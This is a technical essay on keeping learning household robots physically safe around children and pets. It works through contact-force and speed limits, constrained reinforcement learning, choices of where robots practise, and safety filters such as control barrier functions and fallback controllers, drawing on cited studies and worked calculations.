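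The arithmetic is correct, because a lighter body moves away more easily and so takes less force. But the result is absurd as a safety limit, because it relies on a small child's chest withstanding 140 newtons, which is about a fifth of the adult's weight but nearly all of the child's. The permitted speed is proportional to the force the body can tolerate, so if the child can tolerate only half as much as the adult, the limit falls to 0.27. The limit has to be based on tissue tolerance, which nobody has measured in toddlers.

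The safe speed also depends on the arm's height. An arm moving 84 cm above the floor would hit an adult's thigh, where the table's limit is 0.50 metres per second. Researchers struck the head of a child-sized crash dummy at the same height, and the adult limit for the face is only 0.16 metres per second. A designer who considered only where the arm would hit an adult would set the speed about three times too high for a child's face, even before allowing for age.

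### What the evidence on children covers

Most direct evidence comes from tests on dummies. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into a 15 kg dummy representing a child aged three to five. The robot weighed 60 kg alone or 133 kg with an adult dummy on board. At 3.1 metres per second, the risk of serious injury from a blow to the head was 14%. For a blow to the chest, it was 32% with the lighter robot and about 51% with the heavier one. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, they found no significant risk of serious injury from the blow itself.

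Paez-Granados and Billard also used a computer model to estimate milder injuries. It predicted that a child under 18 kg would suffer concussion from a head impact at 0.15 metres per second. This is hard to believe, because a head dropped from a height of about one millimetre reaches the same speed, and toddlers bump their heads harder than that every day. The model was fitted to impacts at 1.0 metre per second and above, so the prediction lies far outside its data. Even so, a test for serious injury does not establish that a slower blow is harmless.

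A child knocked over by a robot may be hurt more by the fall than by the collision. In 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy, hitting the concrete floor would have caused a serious head injury, and the risk was about as high after slow collisions as after fast ones. Real children would fall less often, because they can take a step to catch themselves and a dummy cannot. But if a 15 kg child stands still with the heels 7 cm behind the body's centre of gravity, a steady push of only about 17 newtons at chest height is enough to knock the child over. A robot could stay far below every pain limit and still push a toddler over, so the designer also needs to limit how long the robot may keep pushing, and the robot should yield as soon as it detects resistance.

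The injury thresholds behind these results come mainly from adults. Researchers scale them down using known differences in size, bone stiffness and tissue strength, but Paez-Granados and Billard note that specialists have not agreed on injury probabilities for children. The dummy's chest is also stiffer than a real child's. Other researchers have used different substitutes. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes an experiment in which a 200 kg robot struck a child dummy fixed to a wall, and *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) cites a study that estimated children's injuries from car accidents.

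Researchers have studied pain in children, but not in the youngest. In *Pain hypersensitivity in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, pressure on the base of the thumb began to hurt healthy European children at a median of 45.8 newtons. The model of Behrens and colleagues gives about 86 newtons for adults at the same place. The adult test used a foam pad 3 cm wide, and a smaller probe would hurt adults at a lower force, so the true difference may be smaller. Children with arthritis felt pain at 10.3 newtons, less than a quarter of the figure for healthy children, so a limit based on the average child would not protect them from pain.

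Pressure-pain tests require a child to say when pressure turns into pain. *Current Evidence for Biological Biomarkers and Mechanisms Underlying Acute to Chronic Pain* cites a study of 176 children that found the tests workable only above the age of five. In *Feasibility of quantitative sensory testing in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, Mensink, Eijkelkamp and colleagues (2022) succeeded with children from the age of nine but not with those aged six to eight. Toddlers cannot follow the instructions, and causing them pain to measure their thresholds would be hard to justify.

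### Trapped fingers

A robot can trap a child's fingers in a drawer or dishwasher door it is closing, or in its own hand. Such injuries are common without robots. In *Clinical analysis of 1301 children with hand and foot fractures*, pinching and crushing caused 76% of the fractures in infants and 61% of those in preschool children. Those figures cover only children with fractures. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children*, a study of children under two at a European trauma centre, found that most trapping injuries were bruises and fewer than 9% were fractures. Neither study gives a force limit, because hospitals do not know how much force caused each injury.

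*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of robot hands with several fingers. The nearest rule written with children in mind concerns car windows. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires a window that closes unsupervised to reverse before it squeezes an obstruction with 100 newtons of force. The rule covers gaps from 4 to 200 mm, roughly the width of a small finger to that of a head. A window counts as unsupervised if it closes automatically or if the person who started it is too far away. A robot closing a drawer while the parents are in another room is similarly unsupervised.

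Designers should not treat 100 newtons as a safe force for a child. It is more than twice the force at which healthy children felt pain at the base of the thumb, and the power-window rule requires a window to reverse before reaching it. The reversal requirement is more useful than the force limit, because a robot hand that merely stops when it detects a finger keeps squeezing it. The hand has to open again. This conflicts with the rule that the hand holds a glass until something supports it, so the designer has to decide in advance that fingers take priority.

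Regulators have also accepted some remaining risk. In the Federal Register (2009), NHTSA estimated that power windows caused 6 deaths and 1,955 injuries a year, and proposed automatic reversal for all windows that close at one touch. The agency expected safer switches, which became mandatory in 2008, to prevent most of the severe cases. It withdrew the proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2011).

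### Pets

ISO's table covers only human bodies, and none of the studies above measured what a cat or dog can tolerate. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* cites experiments on live rabbits, but these used the rabbits as a substitute for human finger skin. Veterinary research may contain usable figures that robot designers have not yet adopted.

Human contact limits are unsuitable for small animals. The 140 newtons that ISO allows on an adult's chest is about three and a half times the weight of a 4 kg cat. Scaling the limit by weight is also unreliable, because a tail or a paw under a wheel may break at a force that the animal's chest would withstand. The robotic mower tests with hedgehogs showed that the smallest animals are also the hardest for a contact sensor to detect. Until someone measures how much force animals can tolerate, the maker cannot honestly state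 a safe force for pets and has to keep the robot from touching them, using a floor-level sensor and covered wheels.

### When the robot falls over

Arm speed limits do not reduce the energy released when the whole robot falls. A 30 kg humanoid 1.7 metres tall, modelled as a uniform pole, has its centre of gravity 85 cm above the floor. If it topples, it releases mgh = 30 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 250 joules, by the time it lies flat.

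If the robot fell onto a toddler, the top of the pole would hit the child's head at a height of about 80 cm. At that point it is moving at 5.1 metres per second and the robot has 132 joules of kinetic energy. ISO's limit for brief contact with an adult chest is 280 newtons, which corresponds to about 1.6 joules (the force squared divided by twice the stiffness). Padding cannot absorb enough of this energy, because it would have to compress by 47 cm to absorb 132 joules without exceeding 280 newtons.

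The crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard covered people who fell after a collision and did not include robots falling on people, but a robot falling on a child is clearly unacceptable even without child data. The designer has to make such a fall very unlikely or reduce its height. A robot that kneels before it loses balance falls with less energy, and the wheeled base in the dishwasher example avoids the problem in ordinary use. A humanoid should explore new ways of walking only where no child is closer than the robot's height plus the reach of its arms.

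### Glasses, cans and hot tea

A glass needs both a minimum and a maximum grip force. If two fingers hold it from opposite sides, each must press with at least the glass's weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. For a dry 200-gram glass with a coefficient of 0.4, that is 2.5 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.15, the minimum rises to 6.5 newtons. A full, wet glass weighing 450 grams would need 14.7 newtons, which exceeds the fixed 12-newton limit from the earlier examples. The robot should then support the glass from below or leave it alone, rather than learn to squeeze harder.

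The maker has to set the maximum force by breaking glasses in a laboratory. If 59 randomly chosen glasses all survive 12 newtons, the maker can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such glasses would. This is weak evidence about a glass that has been through a family's dishwasher for ten years, so the test sample should include old and scratched glasses. The maker should also choose a force that nearly all glasses withstand, rather than use the 75th percentile, as ISO does for pain.

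Objects left near an edge can fall later, like the wine glass in the dishwasher example. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) proposes the same 10 cm margin for a humanoid that puts cans on tables in a kindergarten. A 350-gram can that falls 70 cm lands with 2.4 joules of energy, and it could hit the head of a child sitting on the floor. ISO's limit for a brief blow to an adult chest is 1.6 joules.

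Hot tea can injure without any collision. If a mug is 8 cm wide and filled to 1 cm below the rim, the tea reaches the rim when the mug accelerates or brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared. A robot moving at 0.46 metres per second, the speed limit for the adult chest, brakes at nearly twice that rate if it stops within a tenth of a second, so a sudden stop to avoid hitting a child could throw hot tea over the child. Limiting braking to half the rate at which the tea reaches the rim, to allow for sloshing, would lengthen the stopping distance to about 9 cm. The robot would then have to slow down earlier or carry the tea at no more than 0.12 metres per second. A mug with a locking lid is a simpler solution, and limiting the drink's temperature would reduce the harm if the lid failed. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human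 Interaction* that hazards from heat, sharp objects and clamping need their own criteria.

### Choosing a limit without child data

One option is to scale the adult limits, but the results depend heavily on the method. The table shows this for a 4 kg robot arm contacting the chest of a 15 kg child. The second row uses the ratio of children's to adults' pain thresholds at the thumb. The third is based on the assumption that tolerance depends on the body's cross-section, which grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its mass.

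| Basis for the limit | Force (N) | Speed if the child can recoil (m/s) | Speed if the child is against a wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult limit, unscaled | 140 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Pain at the thumb | 75 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Cross-section of the body | 48 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

All three rows use the stiffness of an adult chest. A child's ribs bend more easily, which lowers the peak force but lets the chest compress further, so the designer should not use the lower stiffness to justify a higher speed. Even the lowest figure is only an estimate. The face requires a stricter limit. Scaling its limit by cross-section gives 22 newtons, and with the dummy's 2.7 kg head the permitted speed is about 6 cm per second. At that speed, an arm would take ten seconds to reach 60 cm, which is too slow for most housework.

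Borrowing from toy safety standards is a quick way to set limits, and *Safety experiments for small robots investigating the potential of soft materials* (2019) finds that some of these standards apply readily to small social robots. They are useful for materials, flammability and the shape of parts that a child can touch, but they are written for playthings and do not establish how fast a 30 kg machine may swing its arm. The study also warns that children may behave in ways the standards do not anticipate, such as throwing the robot at someone's head.

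The third option is to forbid contact by stopping the robot whenever a child is within reach. This requires no figure for what a child can tolerate, but the robot must detect the child reliably. A toddler walking at 1.1 metres per second covers 33 cm in the 0.3 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the stopping zone must extend well beyond the arm. Pagliarani and colleagues object that robots that only avoid contact may halt too often to be useful. The robot also cannot prevent every collision. Under the same model, a child who runs into a stationary 4 kg arm at 1.5 metres per second would meet a force of nearly 390 newtons, and limiting the robot's speed would not reduce it.

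For a robot that is still exploring, forbidding contact is the best starting point, because the other two options rely on limits that nobody has tested on young children. A closed gate with a switch can enforce this without a learned detector. The designer should then add the lowest scaled speed in case a child gets past the gate, and soft covers in case the child runs into the arm. The maker should also state whom the limits are meant to protect. A limit calculated for a healthy four-year-old does not cover a newborn or a child with arthritis, and parents need to know that before they switch the robot on.

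## Choosing how and where the robot learns

Contact limits and a closed gate reduce the harm a robot can do while it explores. The maker can also reduce how much the robot explores near people, either by choosing a different learning method or by moving practice out of the home.

Most papers on robot learning focus on how a policy behaves after training. That is enough if training takes place in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody. In a kitchen, the family is exposed to every training attempt. A robot that collides once in 1,000 attempts after training may have collided 5,000 times during training, so an assessor also has to check what the method guarantees while the robot is learning.

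### A budget for harm

The usual way to add safety to reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process combines the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost, such as 1 for each harmful contact and 0 otherwise, and a budget d. Training then looks for the policy that

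- maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
- while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and γ mean the same as before, c is the cost at each step, and E is the average over many attempts. Eitan Altman published a book on these processes in 1999, and work on robots still uses them.

The budget limits only the average. Ignoring the discount, suppose a maker allows 0.01 harmful contacts per attempt. A robot that makes 20 attempts a day could then cause 0.2 harmful contacts a day, or 73 a year, which is more than parents would accept but still within the budget.

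The average can also hide where the harm falls. If the robots in 99 homes never touch anyone and the robot in the hundredth home hits someone on every attempt, the fleet still averages 0.01 hits per attempt. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) points out a similar problem within a single attempt. Adding up the penalties for unsafe behavior lets some moments compensate for others, so a robot can satisfy the constraint without being safe in every state.

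Discounting gives less weight to harm that happens later in an attempt. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a contact 50 seconds into an attempt counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

A single budget also treats a bruise and a scald alike if both are assigned a cost of 1. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a version with a separate budget for each kind of cost. A maker could then allow a few scuffed doors but almost no contact with a child.

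Setting d to zero does not solve the problem, because the robot can only estimate the average cost from its attempts. A true average of zero would mean that harm never happens, since costs cannot be negative, but even 150 days without harm could not rule out a rate of seven harmful contacts a year.

### Putting a price on harm

Most training methods for these problems use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm. The robot learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost. After each batch of attempts, the training program changes the price:

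λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d))

The step size α controls how fast the penalty weight changes. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method from Peking University and several other institutions, uses a cost limit of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and a starting weight of 0.2. If the first batch has an average cost of 0.6, the weight rises by 0.02 to 0.22. If the average cost then falls to 0.1, the weight drops by 0.005.

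This spares the designer from guessing the size of a penalty, as the maker had to do for the knives in the dishwasher example. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an adjustable penalty with several fixed ones. The adjustable penalty gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that kept the robot within the same safety limit.

For in-home learning, however, the penalty rises too late. It increases only after the robot has exceeded its limit, which in a kitchen means after a run of real collisions. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) adds that the penalty can swing up and down during training, and that the method enforces the limit only on average. According to *VLSA* (2025), policies trained this way also lack an explicit mechanism to enforce the limit while the robot is working.

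The starting penalty also matters. On one simulated task, the *SafeDojo* team's robot finished without touching an obstacle in 38% of attempts with a starting penalty of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. A maker would have to try several values to find the right one, and each trial requires another round of learning.

### Expanding a set of safe actions

An older family of methods does offer a safety guarantee during learning. The robot begins with a few actions known to be safe and tries new ones only when a statistical model predicts they will also be safe. The model is often a Gaussian process, which predicts the result of an untried action with a margin of error. The margin widens the more the action differs from those the robot has tried.

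Suppose a robot is learning how fast it can carry a mug of tea, and the tea must not rise more than 10 mm up the side. It starts from a speed known to be safe, 0.10 metres per second. At 0.12, its model predicts a rise of 4 mm, give or take 2. The robot may try this speed because even the upper estimate, 6 mm, is within the limit. At 0.20, the model predicts 7 mm, give or take 5, so the robot has to wait because the rise could reach 12 mm. Trying several speeds in between may reduce the uncertainty at 0.20 to 2 mm. The upper estimate would then be 9 mm, and the robot could try that speed.

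If the model's assumptions hold, every trial stays within the limit with high probability. A comparison in *SafeDojo* places Gaussian-process methods among those that do not avoid violations before they happen. This seems too harsh, since avoiding them is the whole purpose of the safe set. The trouble is that a home breaks all three of the main assumptions:

- **A safe start.** The robot needs at least one action that it knows is safe. If a parent fills the mug to the brim, even 0.10 metres per second may spill the tea.
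- **Smooth results.** Small changes in an action must have small effects. A robot can push a mug towards the edge of a table one centimetre at a time without harm, until the next centimetre sends it to the floor.
- **Actions that can be undone.** The robot must be able to return to where it was. It can carry the next mug more slowly, but it cannot take back the tea that has scalded the dog.

Some methods replace the third assumption with an emergency stop, but stopping does not help a drone, a cart balancing a pole, or a humanoid in mid-step. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues worked on simulated versions of the first two. They trained a safety policy in simulation, then let a second policy explore and handed control back to the safety policy when the risk looked too high.

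Their method still needs prior knowledge. It requires a continuous measure of how close the robot is to failure, which they consider a mild demand because robots have sensors. That is reasonable for balance, because a robot can measure how far it is leaning, but no sensor measures how close someone is to drinking bleach. The method also assumes that the robot's movements have similar effects everywhere, which may not be true in a home with both carpet and wet tiles.

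### Practising in simulation

Current work on household tasks mostly avoids the problem by training robots in simulation, so the collisions are only simulated. Zhang and colleagues applied Lagrangian training to a vision-language-action model that controlled a simulated mobile robot. The robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both, in scenes drawn from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated interiors.

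The team deliberately put hazards in the scenes, including tight corners, obstacles no longer in the camera's view, crowded fragile objects, things balanced near an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation carried a penalty of 1. Training took 15 million steps for the simpler tasks and 25 million for the combined one. At one step per second, a real robot would need 174 days of nonstop training for even the simpler tasks, and it would collide with things throughout.

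The table gives the average number of violations per attempt. The comparison robot learned only to complete its tasks.

| Simulated task | Comparison robot | With a safety budget | With a safety budget, after a change of colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Find and pick up an object | 43.4 | 8.1 or 9.0 | 15.3 |

Zhang and colleagues' paper gives two averages for how often the safer robot still broke safety rules in the combined task, about eight and about nine times per attempt. The headline reduction of 83.58% fits the lower average, and the higher one would make the reduction about 82%.

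The limit on violations explains part of this. The team set it at 20% of the comparison robot's total, which allowed about 2.3 violations each time the robot searched for an object. Researchers commonly set limits this way, and it makes methods easy to compare. But it ties the limit to how badly another robot behaved, while a manufacturer would have to base it on what a family can tolerate.

When the team trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the added hazards, its safety cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. The training method was the same, so the robot evidently has to meet a danger in training to learn to avoid it. The team also gave the robots tasks they could not complete. The comparison robot averaged 71.7 violations, while the one with a safety budget averaged 2.2. This difference matters in a home because people will ask for things that are not there.

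Tayal and Nambi tried to improve on this by measuring safety at the worst moment instead of on average. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position through some sequence of actions. If it can, training rewards only progress on the task; otherwise, training rewards only a return to safety. The safety scores come from a vision-language model, which rates camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

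On five simulated benchmarks, the reported average cost is 57% lower than with the method of Zhang and colleagues. Calculated from the individual results, the reduction is 47% if each benchmark counts equally, or 55% if the costs are added together. The best success rate without any violation was 68%. The method also needs a lot of experience close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where it is least appropriate for a robot to practise in a home.

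### Practising in predicted video

A simulator needs someone to model the objects and the physics. *SafeDojo* instead uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's camera would show after a given movement. The team built it from an existing video generator.

For each scene, the policy generates 16 sequences of movements and the world model predicts a video of each. One network scores how well the task is going, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. Training then favours the sequences that make more progress with less risk, and the policy improves without moving a real arm.

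The world model can predict collisions only if it has learned from some. For each of four groups of tasks, the team trained it on 750 simulated attempts with a collision and 750 without. They then adapted the system to real robots using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so no real robot had to hit anything to provide training data.

The team tested the policy on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks from *VLSA*. When obstacles stood close to the target object, as in training, the robot completed 53.25% of its tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% using Zhang and colleagues' method. When the obstacles stood elsewhere along the robot's path, the two methods performed almost equally, at 49.62% and 49.50% respectively.

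In the real-world tests, Franka robot arms tried five tasks ten times each, with a box in the way. They completed 35 of the 50 attempts without touching the box, while arms using the method of Zhang and colleagues completed 18. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the better method could be from about 56% to 81%.

These tests also show that staying within a predicted budget is weak evidence of safety. The policy's predicted cost was 0.101, half of what the budget allowed, but on one of the simulated tasks the robot still hit the obstacle in 28% of attempts. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the predicted budget does not prove the robot will meet the real one.

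Learning from predicted video comes closest to what a household needs, because nobody is near the robot while it makes mistakes, but its weakness is the predictions. The safety network learned from labels that record only whether a collision happened, so it doesn't distinguish a nudge from a hard blow. Prediction errors also build up over long sequences. Training a world model on bowls and boxes gives it no basis for predicting what a sleeping dog will do when a drawer touches it.

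### Practising on real robots

Simulators and world models are least reliable where objects touch, bend or stick. The company Physical Intelligence has therefore let real robots practise. In both studies below, people judged whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts could take over to correct the robot.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left a large vision-language-action model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the movements it generated. The tasks were driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Each robot practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. On the hardest part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. On the two plug-in tasks, the robots completed the difficult part about three times as fast.

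The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for damage. A person labelled every attempt, chose when the small network should take over, and could correct its movements by remote control. Training penalised the small network for straying far from the large model's suggestions. This kept exploration close to movements the robot had learned from people, although it did not rule out damage.

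Results at the end of training are not enough to assess a method, because they leave out failures along the way. In one comparison, the team trained a version in which the small network could not see the large model's suggestions. On the Ethernet task, this version eventually performed as well as the full method, but it failed considerably more often during training.

Through exploration, the robot also learned a movement that nobody had demonstrated. If the Ethernet plug did not go in at once, the robot pressed and wiggled it until it went in. This works for a plug but would be dangerous if a child's finger were keeping a drawer from closing. The policy also chose its movements in blocks of a fifth of a second. A hand moving at 0.46 metres per second, the adult chest limit calculated earlier, covers 9 cm in that time, so a separate, faster controller would have to react to the finger.

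In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) improved their policy in batches. The robots attempted a task, people labelled the results, and the team retrained the policy before the next round. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. Success rates passed 90% on most tasks, including making espresso, where a spill counted as a failure.

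The trained policy also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is encouraging for fleet learning because the robot had practised elsewhere.

The team says it trains in batches for convenience and sees continuous learning as a promising next step. For a household robot, the pause between batches is worth keeping because it gives the maker time to test each new policy before installing it. A new policy can be worse than the one it replaces. In box assembly, the robots completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round of retraining than before it, and they improved only after the second.

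### Should makers ban exploration in the home?

A maker could decide, or a regulator could require, that robots never explore in customers' homes and that every new policy passes tests before it is installed there. The main argument for this is that robots exploring at home repeat the same mistakes in every household. Suppose a task takes 1,000 attempts to learn and one attempt in 1,000 causes harm. If the maker teaches one robot and copies the policy to 10,000 others, it can expect one harmful event, with a trained operator standing by. If all 10,000 robots learn the task separately, it can expect 10,000 harmful events in customers' homes.

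In-home learning is also slow. At 20 attempts a day, the 400 to 1,000 attempts that Xu and colleagues needed would take three to seven weeks for a single task. During that time, the robot would be running untested policies without the operator who, in the laboratory, labelled the attempts and could take over.

The argument against relying only on tested updates is that homes differ too much. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated homes, changing only the colours increased violations, and Figure's robot failed 44% of its attempts in rented homes. A robot with a frozen policy also can't learn from its mistakes. If it misjudges a low step in one family's home, it will keep misjudging it until the maker notices.

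Banning exploration can cause more harm than allowing it. Suppose a robot with a frozen policy makes 20 attempts a day and causes a harmful contact in 1% of them, or 73 a year. A learning robot makes the same number of attempts, but its rate is 2% for the first 1,000 and 0.2% after that. It causes 20 harmful contacts in the first 50 days and about 13 in the rest of the year, for a total of 33. In this hypothetical example, banning exploration more than doubles the harm.

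But the comparison holds only if practice makes the robot safer, and the box-assembly robots got slower before they improved. It also counts every contact equally, even though forty fewer bumps would not make up for one child being seriously scalded.

A robot that is banned from exploring can still adapt to the home. It can record where its frozen policy fails, and the maker can retrain the policy in a simulator or a world model of the family's kitchen, test it and send it back. A remote operator can also demonstrate how to handle a low step. Both options have drawbacks. The family has to share video of its home, and the maker may have to test thousands of slightly different policies. The simulated kitchen will also lack whatever the cameras missed, such as a loose shelf.

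On balance, the case for a ban is convincing where one mistake could cause a serious injury. It is much weaker where the worst likely result is a crumpled towel, because a ban would prevent little harm and make the robot less useful.

### Matching the place of learning to the risk

To decide how and where the robot learns each task, the maker can go by the worst result that is still possible when the robot's fixed limits on force, speed and reach are working.

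| Task | Worst likely result | Where the robot may explore |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels on a clear table | A badly folded towel | At home, with people and pets out of reach |
| Putting soft toys in a box | Someone trips over a toy | At home, if an adult checks the floor afterwards |
| Putting away glasses | Cuts from broken glass | At the maker's premises; at home only with plastic cups |
| Carrying hot drinks, or handling knives, medicines or bleach | A serious burn, cut or poisoning | In simulation and at the maker's premises |
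| Walking on two legs | The robot falls on a child | In simulation, then in a space with nobody in falling range |

For the last three rows, the robot should arrive in the home with a policy that has passed the maker's tests and stays frozen except when the robot practises with plastic cups. The requirements for the first two rows are less strict, but the fixed limits still apply, because neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a world model can guarantee what the robot will do on its next attempt.

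A task can move to a stricter row of the table even if the robot stays the same. Folding towels on a clear surface is low-risk, but the robot may also have to take them out of a basket where a cat is asleep. Putting away toys becomes riskier when a baby starts to crawl. If the maker cannot check for such changes, it should apply the stricter row from the start.

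## Limiting what the robot can do while it learns

A robot's fixed limits on force, speed and reach must hold on every attempt, even when the policy produces an unexpected action. Engineers can enforce them with components that act while the robot moves, whatever the policy has learned. Many of these protections work only if the robot detects a child or animal in time.

### How a safety filter works

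One common type of safety filter uses a control barrier function to decide which of the policy's commands to block or change. The function calculates a number, h, from the current situation. The number is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an arm near a child, h could be the distance between them minus a 25 cm margin.

The filter allows a command only if it satisfies this inequality:

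dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, which keeps h from becoming negative.

The proof is short if the filter works in steps. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives the condition as h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now), where λ is between 0 and 1. If h starts at 1 metre and λ is 0.1, h is at least 0.9 metres after one step and 0.81 metres after two. Each step multiplies this lower limit by 0.9, which keeps it positive, so h never becomes negative.

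Suppose a child is sitting still 50 cm from the arm, so h is 0.25 metres. If the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt is −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α set at 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the exploring policy commands 0.8 metres per second, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted speed, 0.5. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy chose its speed, so it works just as well after the policy changes.

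The filter requires the child's location. If the camera misses the child, the calculation leaves the child out and the filter lets the arm move at 0.8.

### A walking child and a sensing delay

If the child walks towards the arm at 1.1 metres per second, the condition becomes v ≤ αh − 1.1. At 50 cm, this limits v to −0.6, which means the arm would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second or faster. It may not have room to do so, so the filter should have slowed the arm earlier.

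Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, base h on the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked, instead of the current gap. A simplified version, in which the child walks at a constant speed w, works as follows:

1. The robot takes T seconds to detect the child and start braking. During this time the gap d shrinks by (v + w)T.
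2. Braking at a rate a takes v/a seconds. The arm covers another v²/2a and the child another wv/a.
3. Subtracting these distances and the margin C from d gives h.

Setting h to zero gives the highest permitted speed:

v = √(w² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − w

The table uses the 25 cm margin and the braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared from Parma and colleagues. They used a delay of 0.15 seconds, and the last column shows the effect of a longer delay.

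| Gap to the child | Speed limit with a 0.15 s delay (m/s) | Speed limit with a 0.5 s delay (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.28 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 m | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 m | 0.42 | The arm must already be still |
| 0.5 m | 0.14 | The arm must already be still |

If the designer assumes a delay of 0.15 seconds, the filter allows the arm to move at 0.78 metres per second when the gap is 1 metre. If the delay is really 0.5 seconds, the child is only 6 cm away when the arm starts to brake. They collide at about 1.8 metres per second, roughly four times the limit calculated earlier for an adult's chest. The designer should therefore use the longest delay measured in tests, not the average.

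Even with the right delay, the 25 cm margin lasts only until the arm stops, and a child who keeps walking will bump into the stationary arm about a quarter of a second later. The arm may also lag slightly behind its commands. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), the filter never commanded a position closer than 50 mm to a forbidden object, but the measured gap briefly fell to 49.04 mm. An error of less than 1 mm is harmless, but a heavier or faster arm could lag further.

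A filter can also make the robot less useful. In one 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, the robot completed 41 laps of its task under a conventional speed rule and 994 under a filter that could also steer it around the person. But steering took the arm well off its path, and in a kitchen the arm could sweep a glass off the worktop. A second version, which gave slowing down priority over steering, reduced the average path error by 63%. If no command satisfied all the constraints, it braked as hard as the motors allowed.

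The robot located people with a camera that tracks 18 points on the human body, backed up by radar. A cat does not match that pattern of points, and a baby under a blanket may not either.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the constraints into the robot's choice of actions instead of correcting commands afterwards. Their method converts each action the learning policy picks into a movement that respects the constraints, so the constraints apply from the first attempt. After training in simulation, a real robot delivered a cup of water while a person looked at a phone and reached for an orange. A neural network estimated the distance to the person, so the protection still depended on a learned component.

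### Handing control to a fallback controller

Correcting individual commands may not be enough if the robot is already tipping over. A fallback controller is a simple, tested controller that takes over when the policy can no longer be trusted. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes an early version at Google, used while a real four-legged robot learned new ways of walking by practising.

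A learner policy practised the task, while a recovery policy only stabilised the robot. The team defined trigger states, such as the body being too low or tilted too far, from which the recovery policy could still prevent a fall. When the robot entered one, the recovery policy took over. A simplified model of the robot's physics then predicted its next states, and the learner regained control only if all of them were safe.

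The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, even after practice in simulation. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to nearly zero as the learner improved at the energy-saving walk, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for two-legged balance.

Four falls are tolerable in a laboratory but not beside a toddler. The states that triggered the recovery policy also described only the robot's own body, which its sensors measure directly. When the robot lost its balance on two legs, it caught itself by putting the lifted legs down further out, and in a kitchen it could step on a cat. An assessor would have more to check than with a simple fixed controller, because Google's recovery policy was itself learned and the team tuned some of the switching rules by hand.

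### When stopping causes the harm

The most obvious fallback is to stop, but a sudden stop can spill a hot drink, as the earlier tea calculation showed.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, tested emergency stops with a robot arm carrying water in an open container 8 cm wide. From about 0.5 metres per second, ordinary braking stopped the arm in 0.72 seconds but tilted the water surface by 26.4°, enough for the water to rise about 2 cm up the side. Braking that accounted for the liquid's movement took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.0°. In the extra 0.27 seconds, a toddler walking toward the arm at 1.1 metres per second would come about 30 cm closer.

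At another point in the movement, the spill-aware method stopped as quickly as ordinary braking and still reduced the tilt. But it requires the container's shape and fill level as inputs. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately overstated one property of the liquid model by 50%, the tilt exceeded its limit by about half. They acknowledge that real mugs may be too complex for the model.

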